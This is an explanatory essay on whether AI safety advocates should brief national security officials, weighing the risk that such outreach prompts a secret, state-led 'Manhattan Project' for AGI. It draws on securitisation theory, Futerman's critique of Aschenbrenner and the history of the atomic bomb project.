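# Outreach to National Security Officials on AI Safety, and the Risk of an AI Manhattan Project

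## What is proposed, and what an AI Manhattan Project would be

Some people who fear what advanced AI could do are trying to persuade defence, intelligence and other national security officials to act on the danger. They worry mostly about AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work) and superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at the same work. Their gravest fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down such a system. Several large companies are trying to build AGI, and advocates of this outreach hope security officials could make the attempt slower or safer, or at least make its results harder to steal.

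Critics reply that security officials tend to turn a danger into a race. They expect outreach to lead to an AI Manhattan Project, a secret, state-led effort to build AGI or superintelligence before a rival does, modeled on the American atomic bomb project of 1942–1946. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on setting up and securing such a project, describes growing calls for deeper government involvement. In the most formal of these, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. People often conflate the questions of whether outreach leads to useful action, whether it makes a state project more likely, and whether that project would be as bad as its critics expect.

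An exchange from July 2024 covers most of the dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024). The essay forecast AGI within a few years and, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, predicted that the US government would absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner was promoting this outcome more than predicting it. He drew on the theory of securitisation, which describes how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. He argued that Aschenbrenner's talk of American survival made an AI race more likely.

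One commenter was coming to favor more outreach to national security officials, seeing no other way past the political opposition to any sensible action. Donald Trump had just chosen JD Vance as his running mate, and the commenter believed Vance saw AI safety as a left-wing cause. Security officials, the commenter thought, might still have some influence with Republicans. Futerman answered that national security thinking had a very poor record on such threats. He was also pessimistic about a pause under a second Trump administration, but he did not see why that should make anyone endorse one of the worst alternatives. The commenter then clarified that the proposal was for outreach, not necessarily a Manhattan Project, but expected outreach to lead "more or less inevitably" to such a project.

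Saying that outreach will inevitably lead to a state AI project is a large concession. Someone who believes this and still recommends outreach must think a state project is better than having none. To support outreach while fearing such a project, one has to deny that it is inevitable, which takes a longer argument.

### The case for outreach in four premises

The longer argument for outreach is that ordinary politics will not act in time, that security officials can act, that outreach changes what they do, and that what they do will not be a race. Each of these four claims could be false on its own, and different evidence bears on each.

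Samuel Hammond stated the impatience with ordinary politics most plainly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wrote that policymakers did not have time for a drawn-out process between agencies, or for the notice-and-comment period in which an American regulator publishes a draft rule and collects objections. Futerman answers that technical standards, model testing and some legal duties had all advanced through normal politics, and that the public seemed to take the danger more seriously than governments did. It would be strong evidence against Hammond on this point if a binding law on the most capable systems passed by the usual route before those systems became dangerous, while a run of bills dying in committee would be evidence for him. Much also depends on when one expects AGI. Kannegieter thought the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's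 date of 2027 needed far more scrutiny, and if AGI comes in 2040 instead, even a slow legislature may have time to act.

Security officials can classify research, block exports, vet staff and buy in bulk, and politicians who dislike regulators trust them. But private companies own the data centres and employ the researchers, and an official who fully understands the danger may still find that no statute lets anyone stop a training run (the long computation that produces a model). Good evidence that security officials can constrain these companies would be an order or rule that began in a security agency and made a company act against its commercial interest. Meetings and speeches are weak evidence because they are so common.

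It is harder to tell whether outreach changes anything, because security officials might have taken up AI anyway. Futerman thinks advocates matter a lot. He considers the state project unlikely without a campaign to treat AI as a matter of national survival, and he cites the influence that expert communities had on the issues of nuclear winter, the ozone hole and climate change. Two commenters on his essay were less sure. Stephen Clare objected that Futerman had framed the matter as a choice between narratives and left out incentives, and Charlie Harrison suspected that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric, or more. If they are right, officials will reach much the same view of AI whether or not they meet AI safety advocates, and outreach deserves less credit for good policy and less blame for bad. An official document that adopts an advocate's specific and unusual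 proposal would suggest that outreach had real influence, though finding the same policy in a country without outreach would suggest that it did not.

Even a determined opponent of an AI race may want national security powers used to restrain AI development. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for closing off AGI altogether, and his sample plan begins with the American executive branch asking companies, on national security grounds, to stop all training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. Futerman doubts that the officials who hold these powers will use them for restraint for long. He argues that security establishments have often believed they were in a race when nobody else was racing, and that once officials see a technology as necessary for survival, they do not slow down even with a comfortable lead. The best test would be what officials do when they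 learn that a rival is behind. Clare fairly added that a critic has to show that the security route is more dangerous on net than pursuing an international agreement, which may prove unstable and carries its own risks, including the spread of the technology and lasting authoritarian rule.

### Which officials

The national security community consists of the officials, soldiers, intelligence officers, legislators and advisers whose job is to protect a state from outside threats. In Washington it includes the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the armed services, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories, parts of the State, Commerce and Health departments, the National Security Council staff, and the congressional committees on defence and intelligence. Contractors and think tanks work alongside them. The phrase "national security community" is misleading because it suggests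 a single audience.

Intelligence officers want to know how far a rival's AI has advanced and to stop the rival from learning the same about American companies. Officials who buy weapons are responsible for delivering capability on schedule, and they can see a supplier's safety limits as a fault in the product. Non-proliferation officials have spent their careers restricting and tracking dangerous materials, so they are used to working with inspections and treaties. Biodefence staff ask whether a chatbot could help anyone, rival or not, make a pathogen, and they see the technology itself as much of the threat. Export controllers try to slow a rival by denying it advanced chips, and they take the competition for granted.

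The effect of outreach therefore depends a good deal on whom an advocate talks to and about what. Briefing counter-intelligence staff on the theft of model weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) encourages locks, vetting and monitoring. If weapons buyers are instead briefed on decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower every rival, they are encouraged to try to buy that lead. The advocate can't control who reads the memo afterwards.

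### What would count as a crash programme

A crash programme is a state-directed effort that concentrates money and people, in secret, on building one technology before a rival does. The Manhattan Project had four features that an AI proposal can be tested against. The state chose the goal and gave the orders, including orders to private firms. It directed scarce scientists and materials to the bomb at the expense of other work. It kept the work secret from the public and most of Congress. And it set the deadline out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

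All four features matter. The Apollo programme had state command, enormous resources and a Soviet rival, but NASA ran it in public, so outsiders could see what was going wrong. A secret AI programme would lack that check, and rivals would probably assume the worst.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use a looser test, in which the essentials are massive funding and strategic urgency. They see no need to gather the scientists at a remote site, since computing can run in many places at once and a government could support private companies covertly. A secret crash programme in AI could therefore be hard to spot, because from outside it could look like a set of ordinary companies whose customers pay them unusually well.

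Governments can do a lot with AI companies before they reach that point. The steps below run from the lightest involvement to the heaviest.

| Degree of involvement | What the state does | What companies still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Examines models that companies choose to submit | Whether to submit, build and release |
| Contracts | Buys models or pays for classified work | Everything outside the contract |
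| Mandatory security rules | Orders companies to guard weights, vet staff and report plans | What to build, and how fast |
| Supervised development | Confines the riskiest training to state facilities | Research aims, within limits |
| Single state project | Merges the leading efforts and sets the goal and the date | Very little |

Hammond proposed something similar, with three tiers of risk modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. In the green tier, companies would carry on as before. In the orange tier, which covers models slightly beyond the best existing ones, companies would disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep their model weights private. The red tier covers the largest training runs, which companies could do only in secure government data centres under official oversight.

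People disagree about whether each step leads to the next. A commenter under the online essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* thought the sequence plausible. The United States already controls exports of AI chips, and if the chips matter that much, so do the weights that companies train on them, so the government would help guard those too. It would then notice that methods for training models more cheaply are also secrets, and that researchers carry these secrets in their heads, so the researchers would end up inside a classified project. The essay itself argues that if AGI is an input to thousands of different products, which firms combine with their own tools and data, a government can protect its military uses without controlling the whole industry, as it does with most military technologies. The two accounts agree on most of the steps. Fear of theft is a reason to guard the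 companies, but the case for merging them also depends on believing that one system will decide everything.

### When money is the bottleneck

Even unlimited government spending on a technology can fail if it comes too early. Levin and Maas ask what would have happened if the United States had put 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of its GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932. They answer that it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet broken the problem into parts such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, and nobody would have known where to send the money. They use "surface area" to mean how readily people can divide a problem into pieces and work on them at the same time. Progress depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs until the surface area is large enough for a state to speed up the work by spending more. Levin and Maas call that later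 stage the "runway", and a crash programme is effective only then.

States can misjudge whether a runway exists. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas consider this a sprint that began before there was a runway. They also say there may never be a runway, if a single late discovery suddenly makes existing machines generally intelligent. They think this is unlikely, because the atomic bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all took engineering on a vast scale.

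Proposed signs that an AI Manhattan Project has become feasible include a clear list of sub-problems, a known relation between computing power and performance, several approaches that teams can try in parallel, and fast feedback from experiments. Behaviour can also be a sign, such as a laboratory suddenly seeking and attracting far more money, or a government turning nationalistic about AI research or putting opaque funding into private partnerships. In 2020 these signs suggested that such a project was not yet feasible. No AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion.

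That part of the evidence has since reversed. In March 2025 Aguirre described annual investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and he put the money and staff devoted to AI at the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects. Companies are behaving as if they know the route to AGI, though that doesn't prove they do. The rise in investment also undermines the idea of a state sprint. Levin and Maas envisaged a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which private firms could not match. The Manhattan Project and the moon landing each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, which they scaled to roughly $80 billion a year, and the industry now spends more than that. Aguirre concludes in a footnote that an American Manhattan Project for AI would do little to bring AGI closer, because investment is already at its maximum. He expects it mainly to prompt China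 to copy it, make international limits on AI much harder to agree, and alarm Russia.

He may be discounting a speedup a little too quickly. A state could still pool chips and researchers that competing companies now use to duplicate one another's work. Any speedup would then come more from state control than from extra money, and no one knows how large it would be.

The runway idea also creates a problem for outreach. While governments believe that no amount of money would buy AGI soon, they give up little by cooperating. Levin and Maas expect that once governments believe money would buy it, they will face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off racing whatever the other does. Officials reason that if they can sprint then so can the rival, so they start first, even if they are unsure that the science is ready. To get a busy official's attention, an advocate has to say that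 AGI may be close and that present methods may be enough to reach it, but the same two claims make a crash programme look worth funding. Levin and Maas saw a version of this danger in their own proposal for measuring how near the runway is. They still decided in favour of openness, because shared measures would help democracies notice a rival's secret programme, and they preferred that to governments looking for answers in private.

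### Projects that borrow the name

Some proposals use the language of wartime or Cold War megaprojects for a different purpose. Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety would bring the leading AI companies together under officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would have to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The project would also build government data centres isolated from outside networks, give academic researchers access to large models, and give the government its own computing power.

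He also wanted the state to train models far more powerful than any company could then justify, including some that might be dangerous, to learn what such systems do years before they reach the market. He compared the bomb project's cost, $24 billion in 2023 dollars, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He admitted that this risked creating superintelligence by accident, and preferred to run that risk in a sealed facility. His plan therefore has state command, concentrated resources and a good deal of secrecy, but no rival, and its deadline comes from the pace of the technology. The lack of a rival is a real difference but a fragile one, since a later administration could add a rival without changing the infrastructure. The plan also assumed that a few billion dollars of public money would carry the state well beyond the private frontier, which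 no longer holds at anything near the scale of investment that Aguirre describes.

Aguirre's Apollo project is further from a crash programme. He wants the government to pay for security mechanisms built into AI chips, methods of proving mathematically that a system has a given property (such as a working off-switch), software that is provably hard to break into, and scientific research with AI tools. The project resembles Apollo in its scale and public funding, but its goal is controllable AI, and he would pair it with hard limits on computing power to prevent AGI. Asking an official for an "Apollo project for control" is therefore quite different from asking for a "Manhattan Project for safety", and would leave much less to undo if the political mood in Washington changed.

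### A break-even example

The whole choice fits in one line. Outreach is worth it if

added chance of useful restraint × value of that restraint > added chance of a crash programme × harm of that programme.

Most of the difficulty is in the word "added", which means the chance with outreach minus the chance without it. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that with outreach there is a 30% chance of useful restraint and a 20% chance of a crash programme. Restraint is worth 10 units, and a crash programme does 30 units of harm.

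| What officials would have done unprompted (invented) | Added restraint × 10 | Added crash risk × 30 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid little attention: 10% restraint, 5% crash programme | 20 points → 2.0 | 15 points → 4.5 | −2.5 |
| Headed for a race: 10% restraint, 18% crash programme | 20 points → 2.0 | 2 points → 0.6 | +1.4 |
| Done nearly the same anyway: 28% restraint, 18% crash programme | 2 points → 0.2 | 2 points → 0.6 | −0.4 |

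The outreach and what follows it are the same in every row; only what officials would have done without it changes. If they would otherwise have left AI alone, the advocates drew their attention to it and are largely responsible for the risk of a crash programme. If they were already heading for a race, the advocates added some restraint. With 20 points of added restraint, the answer changes when the chance of a crash programme without outreach passes about 13%. The last row shows that "they would have done it anyway" does not always excuse the outreach, because the same argument can cancel the benefit as thoroughly as the blame. Outreach might also talk officials out of a race they had begun to plan, in which case it would lower the risk of a crash programme, and both this and the added restraint would favour going ahead.

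Real cases will be messier, because a single measure can promote both restraint and racing. A rule that makes companies guard their model weights slows down thieves, but it also builds the vetting and classification that a secret project would need. The harm figure is as disputable as the probabilities, since it compares a crash programme with whatever the companies would have done on their own. For a reader who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a state project is the safest way to reach superintelligence, the harm is negative and all three rows come out in favour of outreach.

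## Theory: how calling something a security threat changes what governments do

Outreach is talk, so it can add to the risk of a crash programme only if talk changes what governments do. Securitisation theory is the main academic account of how talk does this. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and the best-developed case against Aschenbrenner's essay is based on it.

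### From a warning to emergency measures

Securitisation begins when someone with authority (the securitising actor) declares that something threatens the survival of a nation or something else that needs protection (the referent object). The actor also claims that time is short and that ordinary politics will not be enough. If an audience accepts this, officials can take measures that would previously have been unacceptable, such as working in secret, skipping the usual scrutiny of spending, or suspending rights.

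Covid-19 is a familiar example. In early 2020 heads of government, often alongside medical advisers, told the public that a new virus threatened a great many lives. Most people accepted this and stayed at home for weeks or months, under rules that no government could have imposed for an ordinary illness. Influenza also kills people every winter, but schools stay open. Covid was more dangerous, which partly explains the difference, but someone still had to make the case and the public had to accept it. A government can also securitise an imaginary danger this way, or fail to convince anyone of a real one.

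The audience that has to be persuaded depends on the measure. A lockdown needs the consent of most of the public, while a classified research programme needs only that of a president, some officials and a few members of Congress. Outreach to the national security community is aimed at this smaller group, so an advocate could help to securitise AI in Washington while most voters had no opinion on it.

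Wæver intended the theory partly as a warning. According to *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), other scholars wanted security to cover the environment, poverty and gender equality, but Wæver objected that they had not considered how its "us-and-them" logic would affect those subjects. That logic developed as ministries of war gave way, from about 1940, to institutions of "national security", above all in the United States. AI safety advocates who approach those institutions are bringing another subject under security, which is the step that worried Wæver.

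Later scholars added a milder alternative, in which officials treat an issue as a risk rather than a threat. A threat usually comes from a particular actor and calls for defence, while a risk is a set of conditions that might someday lead to harm and calls for safety margins, monitoring and better management. In normal politics, officials weigh the issue against other priorities and compromise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for these approaches in 25 American texts on AI from government, expert groups and the press, and labelled passages by theme. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.32% of the labels concerned regulation and 1.60% concerned militarisation. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%, and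 the report referred to China 696 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute this contrast mainly to institutional differences, since a security commission has a mandate to look for adversaries. They also noticed that the threat language came mostly from the first Trump administration and the risk language from Biden's, but they had too few texts to separate the two explanations. Their method can't show whether the language changed any policy. Their findings do suggest that an advocate who chooses which office to brief also partly chooses how that office will describe the problem.

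### Sears on rivalry and shared danger

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why states so often fail to act on dangers to all of humanity. He defended his Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). He starts from the fact that there is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers have to agree that there is one. In a separate paper, he defined a great power as a state whose own capabilities could destroy humanity. He found that the United States, China and Russia met this definition, though outreach in Washington can reach only the first of them.

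Sears argues that two ways of describing a danger compete for these governments' attention. In national securitisation, the nation is said to need protection, usually from a rival state, and the remedies are military strength and a favourable balance of power. In humanity securitisation, all of humanity is said to need protection, usually from the technology itself, and the remedies are cooperation and mutual restraint. Humanity securitisation is a form of macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be protected (the "referent object") is larger than a state.

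He uses three variables to explain which description wins:

- **The stability of the distribution of power between states.** A government that fears it is losing ground has more reason to see restraint as a gift to its rival.
- **The power and interests of domestic actors who try to persuade the state.** These can be scientists warning of a shared danger or armed services asking for a weapon, and they rarely have equal access.
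- **The beliefs of political leaders about threats.** The same briefing can alarm one president about the technology and another about the enemy.

Sears finds that great powers tend to fear a rival more than the shared danger, and that they then put national power ahead of human survival. He studied ten attempts at macrosecuritisation, and *Against Aschenbrenner* lists four of them as at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons.

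His three detailed cases are the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. He argued that the great powers had securitised AI mainly as a means to national supremacy, and that the escalating rivalry between the United States and China made a shared response less likely. He finished this work before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and before the heads of several AI companies signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023. The tribute *Nathan Sears* mentions a paper he was planning on superintelligence and great-power politics, so he would probably have added to his account of AI.

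Outreach can do little about the distribution of power, but it can affect the other two variables by giving worried scientists better access and by changing what leaders believe. How much that achieves depends on how far the distribution of power alone determines what governments do. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish concludes that the movement had many of the attributes of an influential expert community, but that great-power competition still limited its effect. If that is right, outreach is less able to start a race than its critics fear, and also less able to prevent one.

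Other scholars explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that history will go on indefinitely. A warning that humanity's time may run out is therefore an attack on that system, and policymakers respond by "eternalising" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. They find this response in the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate from 1987 to 1992. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, builds on Sears but attributes the refusal to disarm partly to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. On either account, an advocate who spoke only of the threat to humanity and never mentioned China might still fail.

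### Futerman's application to AI

Futerman takes Sears's theory and applies it to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The argument in *Against Aschenbrenner* has five premises:

1. Whether AI becomes a security issue depends decisively on what people with authority say and what their audience accepts, although material facts make some claims easier to sell.
2. Protecting a nation and protecting humanity usually call for different measures, so the two kinds of securitisation compete.
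3. When national securitisation won in the past, states usually failed to deal with the threat to humanity, and often made it worse.
4. Aschenbrenner's essay is an attempt at national securitisation.
5. Expert communities help to decide which kind wins, and AI safety researchers are such a community.

He concludes that the essay makes a race more likely if officials accept it. Their acceptance would also rule out a moratorium and a single international project, because states that believe their survival depends on supremacy in AI will not trust one another enough for either.

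The fourth premise has the most direct evidence. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", he finds that only 1 clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while 3 refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner also writes that he worries most about China or another adversary stealing the model weights of an automated AI researcher shortly before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI. Futerman takes this as evidence that Aschenbrenner sees the threat as coming mainly from foreign adversaries.

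The classification seems right, although word counts are a crude measure and any essay urging the government to take over AI would be likely to use "national security" a lot. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also place the essay in the national camp, unlike most American expert texts on AI. Their agreement isn't wholly independent, since they thank Futerman for comments on drafts. The counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not whether reading him changed any official's thinking.

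For the fifth premise, Futerman relies partly on the record of earlier expert communities. He adds that people linked to AI safety already held influential posts, including Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute, and that the field had more money and focus than the physicists who campaigned after 1945. Kalish's thesis is evidence against this premise. Futerman himself thought national securitisation of superintelligence would probably be easier to promote than humanity securitisation, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the same access to promote the better of the two.

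One of his supporting arguments is weaker now than when he made it. He suggested that AGI might cost so much that only a government could pay for it, in which case avoiding national securitisation would delay AGI and make a pause easy to achieve. Private companies have since found money on a scale once associated with state megaprojects, so avoiding securitisation no longer delays AGI much, if it ever did.

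### The causal claim still needs proof

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which seems strong partly because of how a term is defined. Sears uses "macrosecuritisation failure" for a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as a threat to humanity's existence, proposes extraordinary action, and does not get a response from states large enough to reduce or remove the danger. The definition therefore already includes failure to deal with the danger. Futerman wrote that if national securitisation leads to macrosecuritisation failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous, and a commenter objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition.

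Futerman conceded that he had worded the point badly and that the definition was imprecise. He could imagine states acting effectively even if macrosecuritisation failed. He said the claim to contest was that macrosecuritisation fails because national securitisation wins.

That claim is plausible but hard to establish from Sears's cases. Describing a threat in national terms may cause rivalry, but the causation may also run the other way, because a government that has already decided to arm has good reason to talk about national survival. If this second effect is larger, an advocate who changed the language would change little else. Sears's framework gives some support to this reading, because his three variables explain which narrative wins. That makes the narrative an intermediate step between the underlying conditions and the outcome, whereas Futerman gives it more independent influence.

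There are also few cases to test the theory on. Even if each of Sears's three variables could only be favourable or unfavourable, there would be eight possible combinations, and he studies three cases in detail and seven more briefly. Scholars disagree about which cases succeeded. Futerman lists nuclear non-proliferation and nuclear winter among the successes or near-successes, while Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has failed. And it is easier to say which narrative was winning once you know how the negotiation ended.

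Timing would be better evidence. Language probably mattered if officials spoke of a race before they planned to join one and then cited the race as their reason, but it probably didn't matter much if the budgets came first. It would also help to compare two periods of similar rivalry in which officials described the danger differently. At least one case already counts against a strict version of the third premise. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the convention that banned them.

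### Rendall on lock-in

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall builds on Sears's work to ask how a technology that endangers everyone gets adopted and then becomes hard to remove. He gives two reasons why this happened with nuclear weapons.

The Collingridge dilemma is that a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about it. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built armed forces, alliances and strategies around the weapons, which made them difficult to get rid of.

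The other reason is that people widely believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but make the war that comes when deterrence finally fails far worse. That failure is unlikely in any one year. If the chance were 1% a year (an invented figure), a leader who serves four years would have about a 4% chance of facing the war (1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>), but the chance over a century would be about 63% (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Each government enjoys the benefits of deterrence and leaves most of the expected harm to its successors, who then face the same temptation. Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason in an earlier article, *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. Surveys fit this pattern, since many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems.

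Rendall thinks this argument is likely to hold for climate engineering but only "possibly" for AI. Many people think superintelligence is a one-time danger that ends if researchers align it, meaning that they make it reliably pursue what people intend. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, remain a risk for as long as they exist. Rendall doubts that AI differs so clearly from nuclear weapons. Alignment may be a long, messy effort that is never finished, and a solution might not last. The risk in any one period could then look small enough to accept, and companies or governments would keep taking the next profitable step without knowing which one would be fatal.

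Rendall's argument supports warning officials early, before too many budgets and careers depend on AI, and successful outreach could bring agreement on the danger sooner. But outreach could also lead to a classified programme, whose staff, contractors and congressional patrons would make it hard to remove. Someone who took the argument seriously would want officials to understand AI early but be slow to build institutions that depend on having it, and it is difficult to ask for both in one briefing.

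Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shifting power, shaping policy decisions and locking in political choices. The warnings about AI, like the technology itself, may therefore leave behind institutions that later governments find hard to undo.

### Who needs protecting, and from what

Hobson and Corry doubt that speaking for humanity is the safe choice, even if national securitisation is dangerous. Replying to an earlier article by Sears, they make several objections to its proposal for "existential security", a policy framework centred on the survival of humanity.

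"Humanity" has no government, so somebody has to decide who speaks for it and what protecting it requires. People have committed much violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, often after deciding that others did not fully belong. Talk of a single endangered species also hides how some groups create far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it. Because a distant risk has no clear end point, emergency measures against every possible catastrophe could spread without limit. Hobson and Corry think the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis leads to surveillance of the whole planet. They fear that a global security elite would run existential security through existing hierarchies and present the interests of dominant states as those of humanity.

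A defender of humanity securitisation can answer that a limit on AI need not look like this. Futerman points out that a moratorium on AGI would directly affect far fewer people than emergency measures on climate change would. States could also restrain one another by treaty without creating a world authority. These arguments address the fear of total surveillance fairly well. They address unequal power less well, because the states with the most chips and the best intelligence agencies would probably do most of the inspecting, and other countries would have to trust them.

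Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise a different problem for Futerman's argument. They argue that the effect of securitisation depends less on who needs protecting than on what officials see as the threat and how they respond. Separating the threat from the response gives four positions.

| | A rival state is the threat | The technology is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect the nation** | Build superintelligence before China does | Stop AI from helping anyone make a pathogen; keep control of systems at home |
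| **Protect humanity** | The "free world" must lead on everyone's behalf | Mutual limits, or a moratorium |

The top right position matters most for outreach. If American officials fear that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon, they may require companies to limit what their models can do in biology, which would also make people in every other country a little safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such measures could lead to wider cooperation, since it is easier to get one government to act than to start with all of them. A policy aimed at a rival can also have good side effects, as when rules meant to stop China from stealing model weights also protect them from criminals.

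Futerman accepts part of this. He makes an exception when people see AGI itself as the threat, although he expects that view to lead toward humanity securitisation. He also treats the bottom left position as national securitisation in practice, because people who believe American values must prevail for everyone's sake tend to do the same things as people who just want America to win.

An advocate could therefore talk to security officials about the technology and say little about China. But an official who believes AI is powerful enough to endanger the country will soon ask who else might have it. Theory alone doesn't show how often a briefing on the dangers of AI makes officials more afraid of China.

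### Whether incentives matter more than words

Harrison's objection to Futerman, that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric, challenges the first premise. A system that can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks is useful to an army whatever anyone calls it. Competition for profit and status also existed before *Situational Awareness*. If incentives alone determine what governments do, advocates don't need to worry about which words they use.

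In his essay, Futerman supports the first premise with a thought experiment about two neighbouring countries. Pollution from a coal plant in one country kills ten people a year in the other. Nobody would expect the second country to bomb the plant, but a missile that killed five people might well bring a military response. The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference, so he infers that people construct what counts as a security matter.

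The example is weaker than it looks, because a missile is a sign of hostile intent and a warning that more may follow, and both are good reasons to treat it differently. But the example does show that people react to the meaning of an event as well as its size, and they have to interpret their incentives too. A commander can see a powerful but unreliable AI system as a weapon to acquire quickly or as a hazard to keep away from the troops. Outreach probably has the most influence while officials are undecided between those views, and much less once contracts and careers depend on one of them.

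### Keeping AI in normal politics

Futerman, like Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, takes seriously the option of not securitising AI at all. Governments handle most dangerous technologies through standards, inspections, liability and ordinary legislation. Biden's executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and makers of drugs and aircraft have long had similar duties. Futerman thinks ordinary regulation could also improve cybersecurity and limit the spread of model weights. Without securitisation, open debate would also continue, so critics could still point out mistakes.

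Futerman nevertheless thinks humanity securitisation, if it succeeds, is probably safer in the long run than normal politics, and ranks national securitisation well below both. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather treat AI as a risk now and move it gradually into ordinary policymaking. They admit that managing a risk indefinitely can make insecurity feel permanent, and that their approach would need trust between rival states.

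Whether normal politics is enough depends on what measures the danger requires. Governments can introduce reporting and testing through normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think registering, monitoring and controlling every AI system above some level of capability would probably need securitisation first, and an order to stop the largest training runs, such as Aguirre proposes, goes further. People who believe testing and liability will be enough can reasonably avoid security officials, but those who think AGI must be stopped will probably need emergency powers at some point. They would have to persuade the officials who hold those powers to treat the technology itself as the threat, even when a rival is also building it.

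## The atomic scientists and the bomb, 1939–1946

In 1939 a few physicists who feared a new kind of weapon warned the American government about it, and six years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Critics of outreach on AI often cite this history because a crash programme followed the scientists' warning. The programme was slow to start, though, and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, the most famous of the warnings, contributed less to it than people usually assume.

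### The letter and the committee

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and the energy would multiply. He saw that this might make a bomb possible and told few people. After Otto Hahn discovered in Germany in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, Szilard urged other physicists not to publish anything that would help the Nazis. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two papers in the spring of 1939 that made a chain reaction look feasible. As Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second paper, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

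Szilard now turned to governments. In July 1939 he and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, visited Albert Einstein at his summer cottage on Long Island. According to the history site Not Even Past, they came because Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and Szilard thought this could only mean that Germany was building a bomb. He first thought of having Einstein write to the queen mother of Belgium, since the Belgian Congo was rich in uranium.

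In the end Einstein and Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August 1939. In the passages that the Library of Congress (2020) quotes, they described a chain reaction as almost certain in the near future, but a bomb only as possible, and perhaps too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Their requests were modest and didn't include a crash programme. They asked for someone to keep the administration in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and more money for university laboratories, some of it from private donors.

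Roosevelt heard the letter's contents in October and set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory. The first grant was $6,000. Ord calls the committee badly run and short of resources. He estimates that the whole American effort spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

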